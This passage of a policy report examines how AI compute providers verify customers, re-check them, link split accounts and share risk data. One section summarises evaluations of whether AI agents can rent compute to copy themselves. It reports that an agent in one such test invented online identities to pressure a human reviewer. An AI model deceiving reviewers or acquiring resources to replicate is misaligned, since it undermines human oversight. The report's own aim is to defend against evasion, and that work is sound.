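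The three timetables work well together because each covers a case that another misses. The provider acts on whichever comes first, and the annual check covers customers that change nothing and use little. The usage steps have to be far below any threshold meant for the largest training runs. Even the hasty buyer's 9.1 million chip-hours come to only about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, so if the first step were near 10²⁶, Alvor would never have reached it. An evader who knows the steps may also open a new account before reaching the next one, which a provider can catch only by matching accounts.

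The table lists the dates of checks, but a check can still miss a problem. If the provider only asks Alvor's administrator to upload a passport again, the administrator, who is a real employee, will upload a genuine one and pass, whoever owns the company. The provider has to ask who owns the company now and compare the answer with the register.

### California's attempt

California nearly made re-checks a legal requirement. Its legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), known as SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. Most of the bill concerned AI developers, but one section covered anyone operating a large computing cluster. An analysis for a California Assembly committee called that section's requirements "know your customer".

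The duties applied when a customer used computing resources "sufficient to train a covered model", meaning one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. The operator had to obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, contact details and means of payment, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. If a customer repeatedly used enough computing to train one, the operator had to "validate the information initially collected" and repeat the assessment "prior to each utilization".

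This re-check was based on usage, but its threshold was very high. It covered only clusters with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers, or half as many on 8-bit numbers, and the bill did not specify which to use. At 40% utilisation, the smallest cluster covered would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. The bill also did not define a "utilization", so renting the whole cluster for a year might have counted as one utilization or a dozen, which would have changed the number of re-checks.

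The re-check would probably have missed a sale like Alvor's even at that scale. The list of information to collect did not mention the customer's owners, so an operator could have validated every item on it without learning of a new ultimate parent. A separate clause let operators ask corporate customers for company contact details instead of an individual's, which protects privacy but makes it harder to notice that different people are in charge. Operators also had to record the network addresses customers connected from and the time of each administrative action. These records would have shown many of the events described above, but the section did not require operators to act on them.

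An operator that broke these rules could have faced a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. California's attorney general could also have sought damages or a court order. A $50,000 penalty is small for an operator with a customer spending more than $100 million.

In September 2025 the governor approved a narrower successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). A summary by the California Legislature (2025) lists safety protocols, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, all aimed at developers. It lists no duty for cluster operators to check customers.

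### Checks that are hard to fake

Re-checking customers is of little use if forged answers always pass. Providers can choose among several kinds of check, which establish different things.

#### Identity documents

In a remote document check, the customer photographs a passport or licence and software looks for signs of forgery. Forgers can hold a fake document up to the camera, or bypass the camera and feed a fake image straight into the system.

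Forged identity documents have become cheap. Das, Pavan Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026), in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, describe the underground service OnlyFake, which sold images of fake passports and driving licences for about $15 each. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000. The researchers also tested publicly available detection models on a kind of computer-generated identity card that was new to the models, and even the strongest model accepted more than 25% of the fakes.

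Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, thinks people may be overestimating the threat. He tried several public image generators and found that they copied the general look of a document but not the physical traces of how a real one is made, such as the texture of special inks. He suspects that OnlyFake relied mainly on ready-made templates and ordinary image editing, with AI in a minor role. His study is qualitative, and he judged the forgeries by what a document expert would notice. A compute provider's software gets a compressed phone photograph, which may lose many of those physical details, so a forgery that fails Vinogradov's standard can still pass the provider's check.

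Commercial products also perform poorly. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested seven document-checking systems in 2025, using genuine documents from Maryland and California and fakes from its own investigators. Five accepted too many fakes and four rejected too many genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One system rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes. A compute provider with customers worldwide has to recognise far more kinds of document than this test covered.

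A forgery that passed a program's check in January will probably pass the same check in July, so a provider gets more from using a different kind of check the second time. If two checks failed independently, a fake with a 13.8% chance of passing each would have a 1.9% chance of passing both. Repeating the same check probably won't lower the chance that far.

One option is to read the electronic chip in a modern passport, which holds data that the issuing state has signed. Das and colleagues rate this as resistant to visual forgery. But it needs a suitable reader and does not fit many remote procedures. An attacker may also be able to relay the signal from a genuine chip elsewhere.

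#### Live presence

A live-presence check tries to establish that a real person is in front of the camera, and usually compares the face with the photograph on the document. DHS got better results with these checks. Ten of 16 face-matching systems met its minimum standards. The best system for detecting fake faces accepted none of the attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. But Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports wide differences among the 18 systems tested, so a provider's protection depends heavily on which product it buys.

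An ordinary video call is a poor way for a provider to confirm a change of administrator. FATF describes a case in which criminals staged a video conference with AI-generated images of a firm's senior executives and persuaded its chief financial officer to transfer $25 million. Calling a number the provider already has on file is safer.

#### Company registers

For a corporate customer, the provider can compare a new extract from the company register with the one it saved at sign-up. The provider gets the extract directly from the register, so a forged document from the customer would not affect the check, and the comparison shows changes in directors or shareholders. However, registers can be out of date and may list only the immediate owner. In Alvor's case, the extract might name only the holding company, and the provider would still have to trace the parent in Beijing. A front company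 with real directors passes this check as easily as a passport check.

#### Hardware login keys

A hardware login key is a small device containing a secret code that never leaves it. To log in, the customer connects the device, which uses the code to sign a message from the provider's website, so a stolen password is useless by itself. This protection is useful because, as FATF warns, malware can copy enough of a victim's digital identity to help criminals get past ordinary two-step logins. An intruder might still take over a session after the customer has logged in, so the provider should ask for the key again before anyone adds an administrator or orders more chips. Because the key proves only that somebody has the device, it protects much better against hijacking than against a customer who sells an account along with the key.

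### AI agents as applicants

Researchers have since begun testing whether an AI system could rent computing power for itself, as Egan and Heim worried. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tests the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. The models were good at navigating compute providers' websites and ordering suitable machines, but all of them failed a simple simulated identity check. The institute expected this to change quickly, because better image generators came out after it ran the test.

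By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time on 11 of these evaluations, up from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The top score for obtaining computing power was 84%. The institute stresses that the tasks are simplified, and it gives no separate score for the identity check, so it is unclear whether that check still stops models. The models of late 2026 are also considerably stronger than those it tested. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions involving Anthropic and OpenAI* reports that in another of the institute's tests, an agent invented online identities to pressure a human reviewer, who turned its request down.

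For small accounts that customers open online, these results suggest that a good live-presence check is a better choice than a photograph of a document. For large accounts, the main risk is that an evader renting thousands of chips can hire real people with real passports, so the provider should put most of its effort into checking who owns and controls the company.

### What banks can and cannot tell us

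Banks have used both periodic and event-driven reviews for years and should know which works better, but no public figures seem to compare the two on cost per review, backlogs or the number of evaders caught. FinCEN's February 2026 guidance shows that it considers routine re-verification not worth the burden, but not that event-driven review catches more evaders. FATF bases its warning signs on the experience of national financial-intelligence units and gives no detection rates. It adds that detection methods can quickly become obsolete.

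Event-driven review does not necessarily take less work than annual review, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a provider has 1,000 corporate customers, and five of them change owners in a year without telling it. Annual reviews require 1,000 checks. If each customer changes an administrator, a card or a login pattern four times a year, event-driven review requires 4,000 checks, or about 77 a week. A team that can handle 60 a week would have 880 cases waiting at the end of the year, and a new alert would then wait almost 15 weeks. If the queue was empty on 1 January, about 365 cases would already be waiting when Alvor's new administrator appeared on 1 June. The provider would review that alert about six weeks later, in mid-July, which is no sooner than it would with the chip-hour count.

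Software can handle most events. For instance, an existing administrator can use a hardware key to approve a new one. Staff then need to review only combinations of events, such as a new administrator, a new payment card and a tenfold increase in chips, all within two months. A buyer who spreads these changes over a longer period would still avoid review.

### Stopping the wrong job

Re-checking harms a customer most when it leads to a mistaken suspension. A training run saves its progress at intervals, so a sudden stop destroys only the work since the last save. If that was an hour ago, a customer with 2,000 chips loses 2,000 chip-hours. It loses another 144,000 chip-hours during a three-day review, worth $432,000 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. If the provider gives the chips to someone else in the meantime, the customer may wait much longer for another cluster of that size. If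 a company uses the chips to serve a finished model to its own users, the suspension stops that service.

The provider therefore need not suspend a customer immediately over an unresolved check. It can first refuse additional chips and new administrators while the existing job keeps running, contact someone it already knows at the company, and set a deadline. Giving Alvor a week's grace at 2,000 chips would allow it 336,000 chip-hours, less than 4% of what the hasty buyer could use before an annual check. The provider should act faster if it suspects a hijacking, because the intruder may be able to copy the customer's data or model, and the real customer will usually want the account frozen.

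Honest customers will also fail some checks. Stricter verification can shut out people who lack the right device or documents, as Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* points out. A customer who fails at sign-up can try another provider, but one who fails halfway through a training run has much less choice. A provider that rejects a customer's passport photograph during a run should therefore offer another way to prove their identity before it interferes with the job.

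## Linking accounts and adding up their usage

A limit on chip-hours works only if it applies to a customer's total usage across all accounts, because extra accounts cost little compared with the computing. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), written as advice to BIS, puts the price of 10²⁶ operations at $350 million or more. Setting up 20 companies to evade the limit, at an assumed $10,000 each, would add $200,000, or less than 0.1%.

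The evader could also avoid the provider's sales team by keeping each account to 512 AI chips or fewer. In 2023, according to Heim and Egan, customers usually had to negotiate with the provider only if they wanted more than that. An account running 512 H100s all year uses about 4.5 million chip-hours, so 16 such accounts would together pass 10²⁶ operations (about 69 million chip-hours) within the year.

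### What an aggregation rule must define

To prevent this, a rule has to add up usage across several accounts. It must define whose accounts count together, what period and unit to use, and who adds up the usage. Existing and proposed rules differ widely on these points.

| Rule | Whose activity counts together | Period | Unit | Who adds it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US currency reports | Cash transactions by or for the same person | One business day | Dollars | The bank |
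| Egan and Heim's scheme | One entity, even if it acts as several customers | Not fixed | Operations | The provider |
| Remote-access rule | All restricted companies at a data centre or linked data centres | At any one time | Aggregate TPP | The data centre, for its chip supplier |

A rolling total of the past 12 months works better than a total that never restarts or one that restarts every January. If the total never restarted, it would eventually flag even customers that train nothing. A company running a finished model on 1,000 H100s, for example, would reach 69 million chip-hours after about eight years. If it restarted every January, a customer could train from July to June and show half the usage in each year. Twelve months is also long enough for a large training run, which Heim and Egan calculate would take at least 48,000 H100s to finish in 60 days. An evader could still stretch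 the run over several years, but the model would probably be out of date by the end.

A yearly count can understate how much computing power a customer has, because the count restarts each year while the old chips keep working. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, would have let each customer buy 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, according to National Law Review, or about 1,700 H100s. A customer who bought that amount three years running would have had about 5,100 chips.

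Providers are the obvious choice to add up usage, since they have the billing records. Customers do not usually share an AI chip, as Heim and Egan point out, so each chip-hour belongs to one account. It is less clear which sites an operator must add together under the remote-access rule. Morrison Foerster lists how to do this among the main subjects for public comment. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to restricted companies from the rest.

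### When accounts have the same controller

Ownership is the clearest definition of common control. A usage threshold could be based on the ultimate parent company, as the remote-access rule is, so that two subsidiaries of the same parent count together even if they don't coordinate.

This definition groups some accounts whose work is unrelated. An investment fund may own 30 software firms that compete with each other, and their combined usage does not measure any single training run. The definition also misses an evader who has 20 front companies in the names of 20 different people.

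If the rule uses a percentage of ownership, it needs a method for measuring ownership through chains of companies. Suppose a parent owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 40% of a customer. Multiplying the two gives the parent 24%, just under the 25% threshold that US banks use. But the parent controls the holding company, so it controls the full 40% vote, which may be enough to run the customer if the other shareholders are small. A rule that counts votes under common control would cover this case.

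The remote-access rule also covers control without share ownership. For a usage threshold, accounts could count as under common control if the same people give the orders, hold the administrator logins or pay the bills. This test is harder to evade than one based on shares, because somebody has to run the accounts, but the provider has to infer control from indirect evidence.

The definition closest to the purpose of a training threshold would count accounts together when they are used to work on the same model. It would group independent companies that pool their computing, but not the fund's 30 firms. But a provider normally cannot see which model a customer is training. A workable compromise is to group accounts that have the same ultimate parent or are controlled in practice by the same party, and then let customers show that their projects are separate.

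### Matching accounts as record linkage

A provider rarely has proof that the same person or organization controls two accounts. It usually has only indirect evidence, such as a shared payment card, network address or director's name. Statistical offices use a method called record linkage for a similar problem, finding entries about the same person in different files.

The method starts with the prior odds, which are the odds that two accounts picked at random have the same controller. Each detail the accounts share multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio:

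likelihood ratio = share of linked pairs with the detail in common ÷ share of unrelated pairs with the detail in common

A detail that unrelated accounts often share has a ratio close to 1 and changes little, while one they almost never share has a high ratio.

A hypothetical provider with 2,000 business accounts has 1,999,000 possible pairs of accounts. If 200 of those pairs are linked, the prior odds that any given pair is linked are about 1 to 10,000. The percentages below are also hypothetical, because compute providers do not appear to publish such figures.

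| Shared detail | Linked pairs that share it | Unrelated pairs that share it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment instrument | 20% | 0.01% | 2,000 |
| Access network | 40% | 2% | 20 |
| Named director | 25% | 0.5% | 50 |

For two accounts that share all three:

1/10,000 × 2,000 × 20 × 50 = 200

The odds are 200 to 1 that they have the same controller, a probability of 99.5%. If the provider has no payment data and sees only the network and the director:

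1/10,000 × 20 × 50 = 1/10

That is a probability of 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the provider knows that the two accounts pay in different ways, the probability drops further, to about 7%.

The provider must then decide how much evidence to require. In the invented example, different tests would give these results:

| The pair shares at least | Probability of common control | Linked pairs found, out of 200 | Unrelated pairs flagged |
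|---|---|---|---|
| Network and director | 9% | 20 | 200 |
| Payment | 17% | 40 | 200 |
| Payment and network | 80% | 16 | 4 |
| Payment and director | 91% | 10 | 1 |
| All three | 99.5% | 4 | Almost none |

The pairs that the strictest test flags are almost always linked, but it misses 196 of the 200 linked pairs. An evader who knows that the provider relies on payment data will also use a different card for each account.

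The same match is less conclusive at a larger provider. A provider with 20,000 accounts has 100 times as many pairs. If the number of linked pairs grows only tenfold, the prior odds that a pair is linked fall to 1 to 100,000, and a match on all three details raises them to 20 to 1 instead of 200 to 1.

#### When one fact explains every match

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the details are independent among unrelated pairs of accounts, and also among linked pairs. Within each group, sharing a card must not make two accounts more likely to share a network or a director, but in practice it often does.

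Suppose two start-ups hire the same business-services firm. The firm pays their cloud bills from its own account, rents them desks on its office network and supplies a director for each company. They match on all three details, yet the only thing they have in common is that firm. If most unrelated accounts that share a payment instrument are clients of such firms, they may share networks and directors about as often as linked accounts do. Those two ratios then fall to about 1, which leaves only the payment ratio:

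1/10,000 × 2,000 × 1 × 1 = 1/5

The probability of common control falls from 99.5% to 17%.

A provider can reduce this error by treating details that come from the same source as a single piece of evidence. It can also adjust a ratio for how common the detail is, since a network used by only two accounts is much better evidence than one used by 300. The provider needs confirmed cases to set any of these ratios well, and it will have few such cases if it has caught few evaders.

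#### One wrong link

After matching pairs of accounts, the provider groups them into clusters. If account A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and C have nothing in common. This helps against an evader who changes a few details with each new account, but one wrong match can also put unrelated customers in the same cluster.

A hospital group might have five accounts and 40 million chip-hours, and an animation studio three accounts and 35 million, both well below 69 million. A single false link between any of the 15 possible pairs of hospital and studio accounts would combine all eight accounts into one cluster with 75 million chip-hours, which is above 69 million. Even at odds of 200 to 1, about one link in 200 is wrong, so a provider with many accounts should expect some false links.

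The provider can require at least two independent links before it merges groups, or ask an analyst to examine any single link that joins two groups. Both precautions will also break up some real clusters, which seems acceptable if the alternative is to treat a hospital as an evader.

### Adding up a cluster

A provider can add chip-hours directly only if the chips are the same. Otherwise, it has to convert them to operations first. In another invented cluster, two accounts use chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and two use chips twice as fast, all at 40% utilisation.

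| Account | Chip | Chip-hours in the past 12 months | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Standard | 22 million | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| B | Standard | 20 million | 2.9 × 10²⁵ |
| C | Fast | 9 million | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| D | Fast | 8 million | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | | 59 million | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |

Each account uses less than a third of the 10²⁶ threshold, so none triggers the 50% warning, but together they exceed the threshold. A provider that treated every chip as standard would count 59 million chip-hours, below the 69 million cutoff, and miss the cluster.

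The result depends on every link being right. Without account D, the total is about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold. If the only evidence for D is a shared network and director, there is a 9% chance that D belongs in the cluster, and the provider has little basis for saying that the customer exceeded the threshold. The provider should therefore spend most of its effort on the links that determine whether a total exceeds the threshold.

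Even a correct total does not show that anyone trained a large model, because the customer may have spread its computing over many small jobs. Heim and Egan recommend total usage only as a first filter. When a total exceeds the threshold, the provider should check the customer by asking who controls the accounts and what they are for.

### What banks learned about splitting

US banks have long had to apply their $10,000 reporting limit to split transactions. A bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. This applies across branches, so a customer who deposits $6,000 in cash at each of two branches on Monday triggers a report if the bank knows about both deposits. Depositing $6,000 on Monday and $6,000 on Tuesday does not trigger one.

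Under FinCEN guidance from 2012, a bank presumes that separately incorporated businesses with a common owner are independent. It adds their cash transactions together only if the facts suggest otherwise, for instance if the businesses share staff and premises or repeatedly pay each other's expenses. That presumption would work poorly for compute rental, because setting up another company is one of the cheapest ways to split an order.

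The offence of structuring covers transactions split across different days, even if the money is lawful. Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, pleaded guilty to structuring in 2015. He had withdrawn $952,000 in amounts below $10,000 after his bank asked about larger withdrawals.

The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, also used the law to seize money from small businesses that made regular deposits just below $10,000, without accusing them of any other crime. The agency said in 2014 that it would generally stop doing this when the money came from a legal source, and Congress passed a law limiting such seizures in 2019.

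In recent years banks and other businesses have filed roughly 20 million currency reports a year. A low threshold can thus produce a lot of paperwork, but the number of reports does not measure how much structuring banks detect, because successful structuring leaves no report. The $10,000 threshold also stayed the same for decades while prices rose, so it covered ever smaller sums in real terms.

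A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would produce far fewer reports. In 2023 Heim and Egan estimated that fewer than a dozen developers were training on that scale. They expected the computing used for training to keep doubling every six to 12 months, so a fixed threshold would cover more customers each year, much as the banks' threshold did.

Lawmakers could also make it an offence to split computing in order to avoid a check. US export law already forbids acting with intent to evade its rules, but a separate training threshold would need its own provision. Prosecutors would have to prove the purpose of the split, which would often be difficult because a company may open several accounts to keep its budgets separate or to stop an intruder in one account from reaching the others.

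### Where linking fails

#### Companies that share nothing

Record linkage finds evaders who are careless or trying to save money. A well-funded evader can give each front company its own director, bank account, office and network. The provider then finds no matches, so the odds stay close to the prior of 1 to 10,000. It can still compare ownership records, but the evader may register the companies in countries where those records are closed or false. In its remote-access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. Those threats might eventually lead to better ownership registers, but they don't help providers check ownership now.

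#### Several providers

A provider can add up usage only across the accounts it can see, so an evader who uses several providers defeats the method unless those providers share information. Heim and Egan also suggest a cruder measure. Every six months, the Commerce Department would collect figures from US providers on how much computing power customers in each region had contracted for. A sharp rise in small orders from China could indicate splitting, but it could also mean that Chinese developers were sending small jobs abroad to free their own chips for training. The figures would not identify any customer, and front companies in other countries would be counted under those countries.

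#### Universities and consultancies

A university may have 60 laboratories that use one campus network and pay through one finance office. The provider should link their accounts because the laboratories are legally part of one organisation, but it would be wrong to conclude that they were training one large model. A consultancy's engineers may log in to 40 clients' accounts from the same office, which makes unrelated companies look linked.

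A provider can handle both cases by recording the shared arrangement in advance. The university could register each laboratory as a separate project with a named head, and the consultancy could declare which accounts it manages. The provider would then give little weight to the shared network or payment. An evader could try to hide among the registered projects, so a laboratory that suddenly rents thousands of chips should still have to explain why.

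#### Distributed training

Splitting one training run across several accounts normally leaves a trace in network traffic, because the chips have to exchange model updates constantly, whichever account they belong to. Heim and Egan note that training clusters usually have little traffic in or out. Heavy, regular traffic between two customers' clusters would therefore suggest a common project, and a provider can measure the volume of that traffic without reading its contents.

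Distributed training weakens this evidence. Each cluster trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the clusters exchange updates only occasionally. Suppose each update is 200 gigabytes, about the size of a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) at two bytes each:

exchange every 10 seconds: 160 gigabits per second

exchange every hour: about 0.44 gigabits per second

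An ordinary data-centre internet connection can easily carry the hourly exchange, which could look like a routine backup, though its regular timing might still make it stand out. The method also makes it easier to spread a run over several providers, so that no provider sees all the traffic. It is uncertain how well the method works for runs as large as 10²⁶ operations, and an evader would have to accept any loss in efficiency.

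### Data, analysts and disputes

Egan and Heim expect that providers already look for one customer posing as several, in order to enforce their own terms and conditions. A legal duty would require them to look more thoroughly and to keep evidence for a regulator.

Financial firms in the United States and Canada spent an estimated $56.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. Heim and Egan argue that compute KYC would affect far fewer customers than financial checks do because its threshold is high, and this is true of full checks. But to find an evader who splits an order across smaller accounts, a provider also needs payment, network and ownership data on many accounts far below the threshold.

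The provider can keep the matching manageable by ignoring accounts below 1% of the threshold. This leaves out any account that uses less than about 80 H100s all year, and an evader would need more than 100 accounts to reach the threshold without being matched. The provider would have to keep the data, including data on closed accounts, for at least the 12 months over which it adds up usage. The data would show who pays for whom and who works with whom, so it would be valuable to a thief and sensitive under privacy law.

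Analysts are the other large expense. In the invented example, the test based on network and director flags 220 pairs. If each pair takes three hours to check, one analyst would need about four months. At a provider with ten times as many accounts, the same test would flag about 20,000 unrelated pairs, enough work for more than 30 full-time analysts. Most of these accounts would be too small to matter even if they were linked. If the software adds up usage first and sends analysts only the clusters above half the threshold, they should have very few cases to check.

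A customer who disputes a link needs to know why the provider made it. But telling the animation studio that it shares a director with the hospital group would reveal that the hospital group is a customer, and would show a real evader which detail to change next time. The provider can instead ask the studio to name its owners, its directors and the people who run its accounts, then compare the answers with the hospital group's records. If the answers don't settle the matter, someone outside the provider could examine both sets of records in confidence.

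## Shared risk databases among compute providers

A provider that refuses a suspicious customer normally keeps the reason to itself, so the customer can take the same papers to the next provider. Suppose each provider recognises an evader 80% of the time, and their checks fail independently. An evader who tries ten providers then gets past at least one of them with a probability of:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

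If the other nine providers learned of the first refusal and acted on it, the evader would have only one real attempt and a 20% chance of success. The actual gain from sharing is probably smaller, because a forgery that one provider spots will often fail at others even without a warning.

Sharing refusals also spreads mistakes. If each provider wrongly refuses 1% of honest customers, nearly all of those refused can rent from another provider, but a list that every provider obeyed would shut them out of the whole market. If 10,000 honest applicants and 20 evaders each went through a single check that caught 80% of evaders, a list of everyone refused would contain 100 honest customers and 16 evaders.

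A shared database therefore needs stronger evidence to list a customer than a single provider needs to refuse one. It also needs to record more than company names, because an evader can register a new company cheaply. Directors, owners and payment details are harder to replace, but they can also falsely link unrelated customers, as they do in account matching.

### Four designs

Providers could share a list of refused customers, answer each other's questions, use a common identity-checking service, or consult a government-run register.

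| Design | What goes in | Proof required | Who can read it | Correction and expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common list of refused customers | Name, register number, directors, type of suspicion, date, and the provider that made the entry | Evidence strong enough to support a report to the police | Any member that receives an application from the customer | The provider that made the entry must correct it; entries lapse after a fixed period |
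| Query service | Nothing central; providers keep their own records | A specific reason to ask, and documents behind any positive answer | Only the providers in that exchange | Each provider corrects its own file and stops answering when it deletes the record |
| Identity-checking utility | Identity and ownership papers of all customers, without any suspicions | Identity documents and company-register extracts | Providers that the customer authorises | The customer reports changes; the file lapses without a regular re-check |
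| Government register | Companies and people that an agency considers evaders | The agency's findings, which may include secret intelligence | Providers only, or the public | The customer petitions the agency; periodic review can remove old entries |

A shared list warns providers fastest. It does the least harm if a match only requires the provider to investigate, because a second, more careful check can clear many of the honest customers on the list. The list must also record why a provider refused a customer. A refusal under a blanket policy, such as some chip sellers' reported ban on Chinese customers, is not evidence that the customer lied.

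A query service has no central database for a thief to steal. But a provider that asks a competitor about a customer reveals that the customer is looking for chips, which is valuable information when a single order can be worth tens of millions of dollars. An answer of "no" can mean either that the other provider checked the customer and found nothing or that it has never heard of the customer. Providers also have to avoid treating a query as a sign of guilt, because otherwise a customer who asks five providers for a quote could look suspicious.

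An identity-checking utility makes it harder for a customer to give different providers different accounts of its ownership. It also saves honest customers from sending the same documents to each provider. However, a provider does not learn from it that another provider has refused the customer, and a front company that deceives the utility will pass the identity check at every provider that relies on it.

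The Entity List already works as a public government register. A committee of several agencies adds companies by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, and entries do not expire automatically. Publication warns every provider at once, but it also alerts evaders, who can then set up a new company. A confidential register avoids this, but a customer may never find out why no provider will rent to it.

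### Matching without disclosure

Providers could hide their customers' names by hashing them. A hash function turns any text into a short code. The same text always produces the same code, and nobody can calculate the text from the code. Two providers could exchange codes and look for matches.

Hashing customers' names or company numbers gives weak protection because anyone can hash guesses and look for matches. A British company number has eight characters, usually all digits, which allows 100 million combinations. A modern graphics card can compute more than a billion common hashes a second, so it could try every combination in about a tenth of a second. Providers can mix a secret key into the hash to keep outsiders from doing this, but any member that holds the key can still guess.

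Private set intersection solves much of this problem. It lets two providers find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. Egan and Heim mention it as a way for compute providers to share information.

1. Both providers convert each company's register number into a starting number by the same public method.
2. Each provider "locks" its own numbers by raising them to a secret power, and sends the results to the other.
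3. Each provider applies its own lock to the numbers it has received.
4. They compare the numbers that now carry both locks. The order of locking makes no difference, so the same company produces the same final number on both lists.

In a toy example with small numbers, each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Provider North lists companies P and Q, and its secret operation is squaring. Provider South lists P and R, and its secret operation is cubing.

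| Entry | Starting number | After the owner's lock | After both locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| North's P | 3 | 9 | 16 |
| North's Q | 6 | 13 | 12 |
| South's P | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| South's R | 2 | 8 | 18 |

North sends 9 and 13, and South returns them in the same order as 16 and 12. North then squares South's 4 and 8 to get 16 and 18. North sees 16 on both lists and knows from the order that it stands for company P. North does not learn that R is on South's list, and South does not learn about Q. Anyone could undo locks this small, but real systems use numbers so large that no known computer can undo them in a reasonable time.

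The calculation takes little computing time. If each lock takes a ten-thousandth of a second, a provider can lock a list of 100,000 companies in ten seconds.

A dishonest provider can still put thousands of guesses on its own list and see which ones match. An independent operator could prevent this by limiting the length of lists, or by signing each entry after seeing evidence for it. Exact matching misses a company if one provider has mistyped its number. The method also does not test whether an entry is true, so the providers still have to discuss the evidence after a match.

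Related techniques could help detect customers who split their usage across several providers. If a customer has used 30 million chip-hours at one provider and 45 million at another, the two providers can calculate that the total exceeds 69 million without revealing their figures to each other. They first have to establish that both accounts belong to the same customer.

### The consortium idea for cloud providers

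The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed US rule that never became final, offered cloud providers an incentive to cooperate. A provider could ask the Secretary of Commerce to exempt it from the duty to identify its customers if it ran a programme to deter abuse. The programme had to identify signs of malicious cyber activity, detect them and respond, for example by suspending an account or accepting only trusted forms of payment. The provider also had to oversee its resellers and update the programme as threats changed.

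Membership of a consortium for "privacy-preserving data sharing and analytics" would have counted in favour of a provider seeking the exemption. The consortium was meant to give smaller providers tools and expertise, and members would have had to document how they used what they learned. Exempt providers would still have had a separate duty to report large AI training runs by foreign customers, so they would have had to identify some of the customers who matter most for compute KYC.

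The proposal restricted access to customers' identity records but left providers free to share "threat information" with each other, consortia and the government where the law allowed it. A report that a customer had used a stolen identity to attack a computer network would probably have qualified, but a report that a customer had refused to name its owners might not have. Providers would also have reported to the government each year how often they refused to open an account, according to a summary by the law firm DWT. Other providers could not have used these counts to identify the customers who had been refused.

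Industry groups preferred the exemption to compulsory customer identification, which a presidential advisory committee had criticised in 2023. SIIA, a trade association for software companies, argued that identification might not deter malicious users and would increase costs and raise privacy concerns. The i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) asked for clear guidance on how a provider could qualify for the exemption.

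*Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* (Kelly and Saade, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for a consortium. Kelly and Saade wrote it for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, after a year of discussions with a working group of mainly cloud providers. Microsoft partly funded the project. The plan draws on practical experience, but it also reflects the views of companies that would have to pay for compulsory checks.

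Kelly and Saade want the consortium to start with US cloud providers of all sizes. Reputable foreign providers could join later, followed by cybersecurity firms, which see parts of an attacker's network that cloud providers can't see. A non-profit trade association would run the consortium, preferably one that already exists. Members would begin by exchanging advice and warning signs informally. They would then agree on common data formats and test the technology before connecting their detection systems.

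Government agencies would not be members, though they could exchange tips and briefings with the consortium. Kelly and Saade fear that if agencies joined, the public would see the consortium as a surveillance programme, and courts might treat its members as agents of the government, which would subject them to constitutional limits on searches. Keeping agencies out would also make it easier to share records, because US law on stored communications generally forbids cloud providers from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, but lets them give private companies records that do not include the contents of communications.

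#### Training a shared detector

For the final stage, Kelly and Saade recommend federated learning, in which providers train a common detection model without pooling their data. Each provider trains a copy on its own abuse records and shares only the changes to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A central server averages these changes and distributes an improved model. Providers can add random noise to their changes or encrypt them for extra privacy, though noise may make the model less accurate.

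They leave several questions open, such as how much influence each member should have. If influence were proportional to the number of records, a provider with 9,000 of 10,000 records would determine 90% of the average. A malicious member could also train its copy on false records so that the common model overlooks certain customers. A complicit provider would have a motive to do this.

The method suits Kelly and Saade's main concern, which is hackers who rent small servers, use them briefly and abandon them. Providers see many such cases and can train a model on them. A front company that rents 2,000 chips to train a language model may behave exactly like an honest customer, and providers have few confirmed cases of such companies to learn from. Comparing owners, directors and documents seems more useful for large AI rentals and needs much simpler technology.

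#### An exemption that could disappear

The government could have revoked the exemption at any time. A provider that had relied on it would then have had no identification programme, and violations carried a civil penalty of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Kelly and Saade expected many providers to choose compulsory identification as the safer option. The Institute had asked BIS to publish minimum standards, suspend the deadline for providers that were trying to qualify, and give them a chance to fix problems before losing the exemption. There is no final rule, so providers cannot earn an exemption by joining a consortium.

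### What happened to similar schemes in finance

Banks and other businesses have tried versions of most of these designs.

| Scheme | Members | What they share | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
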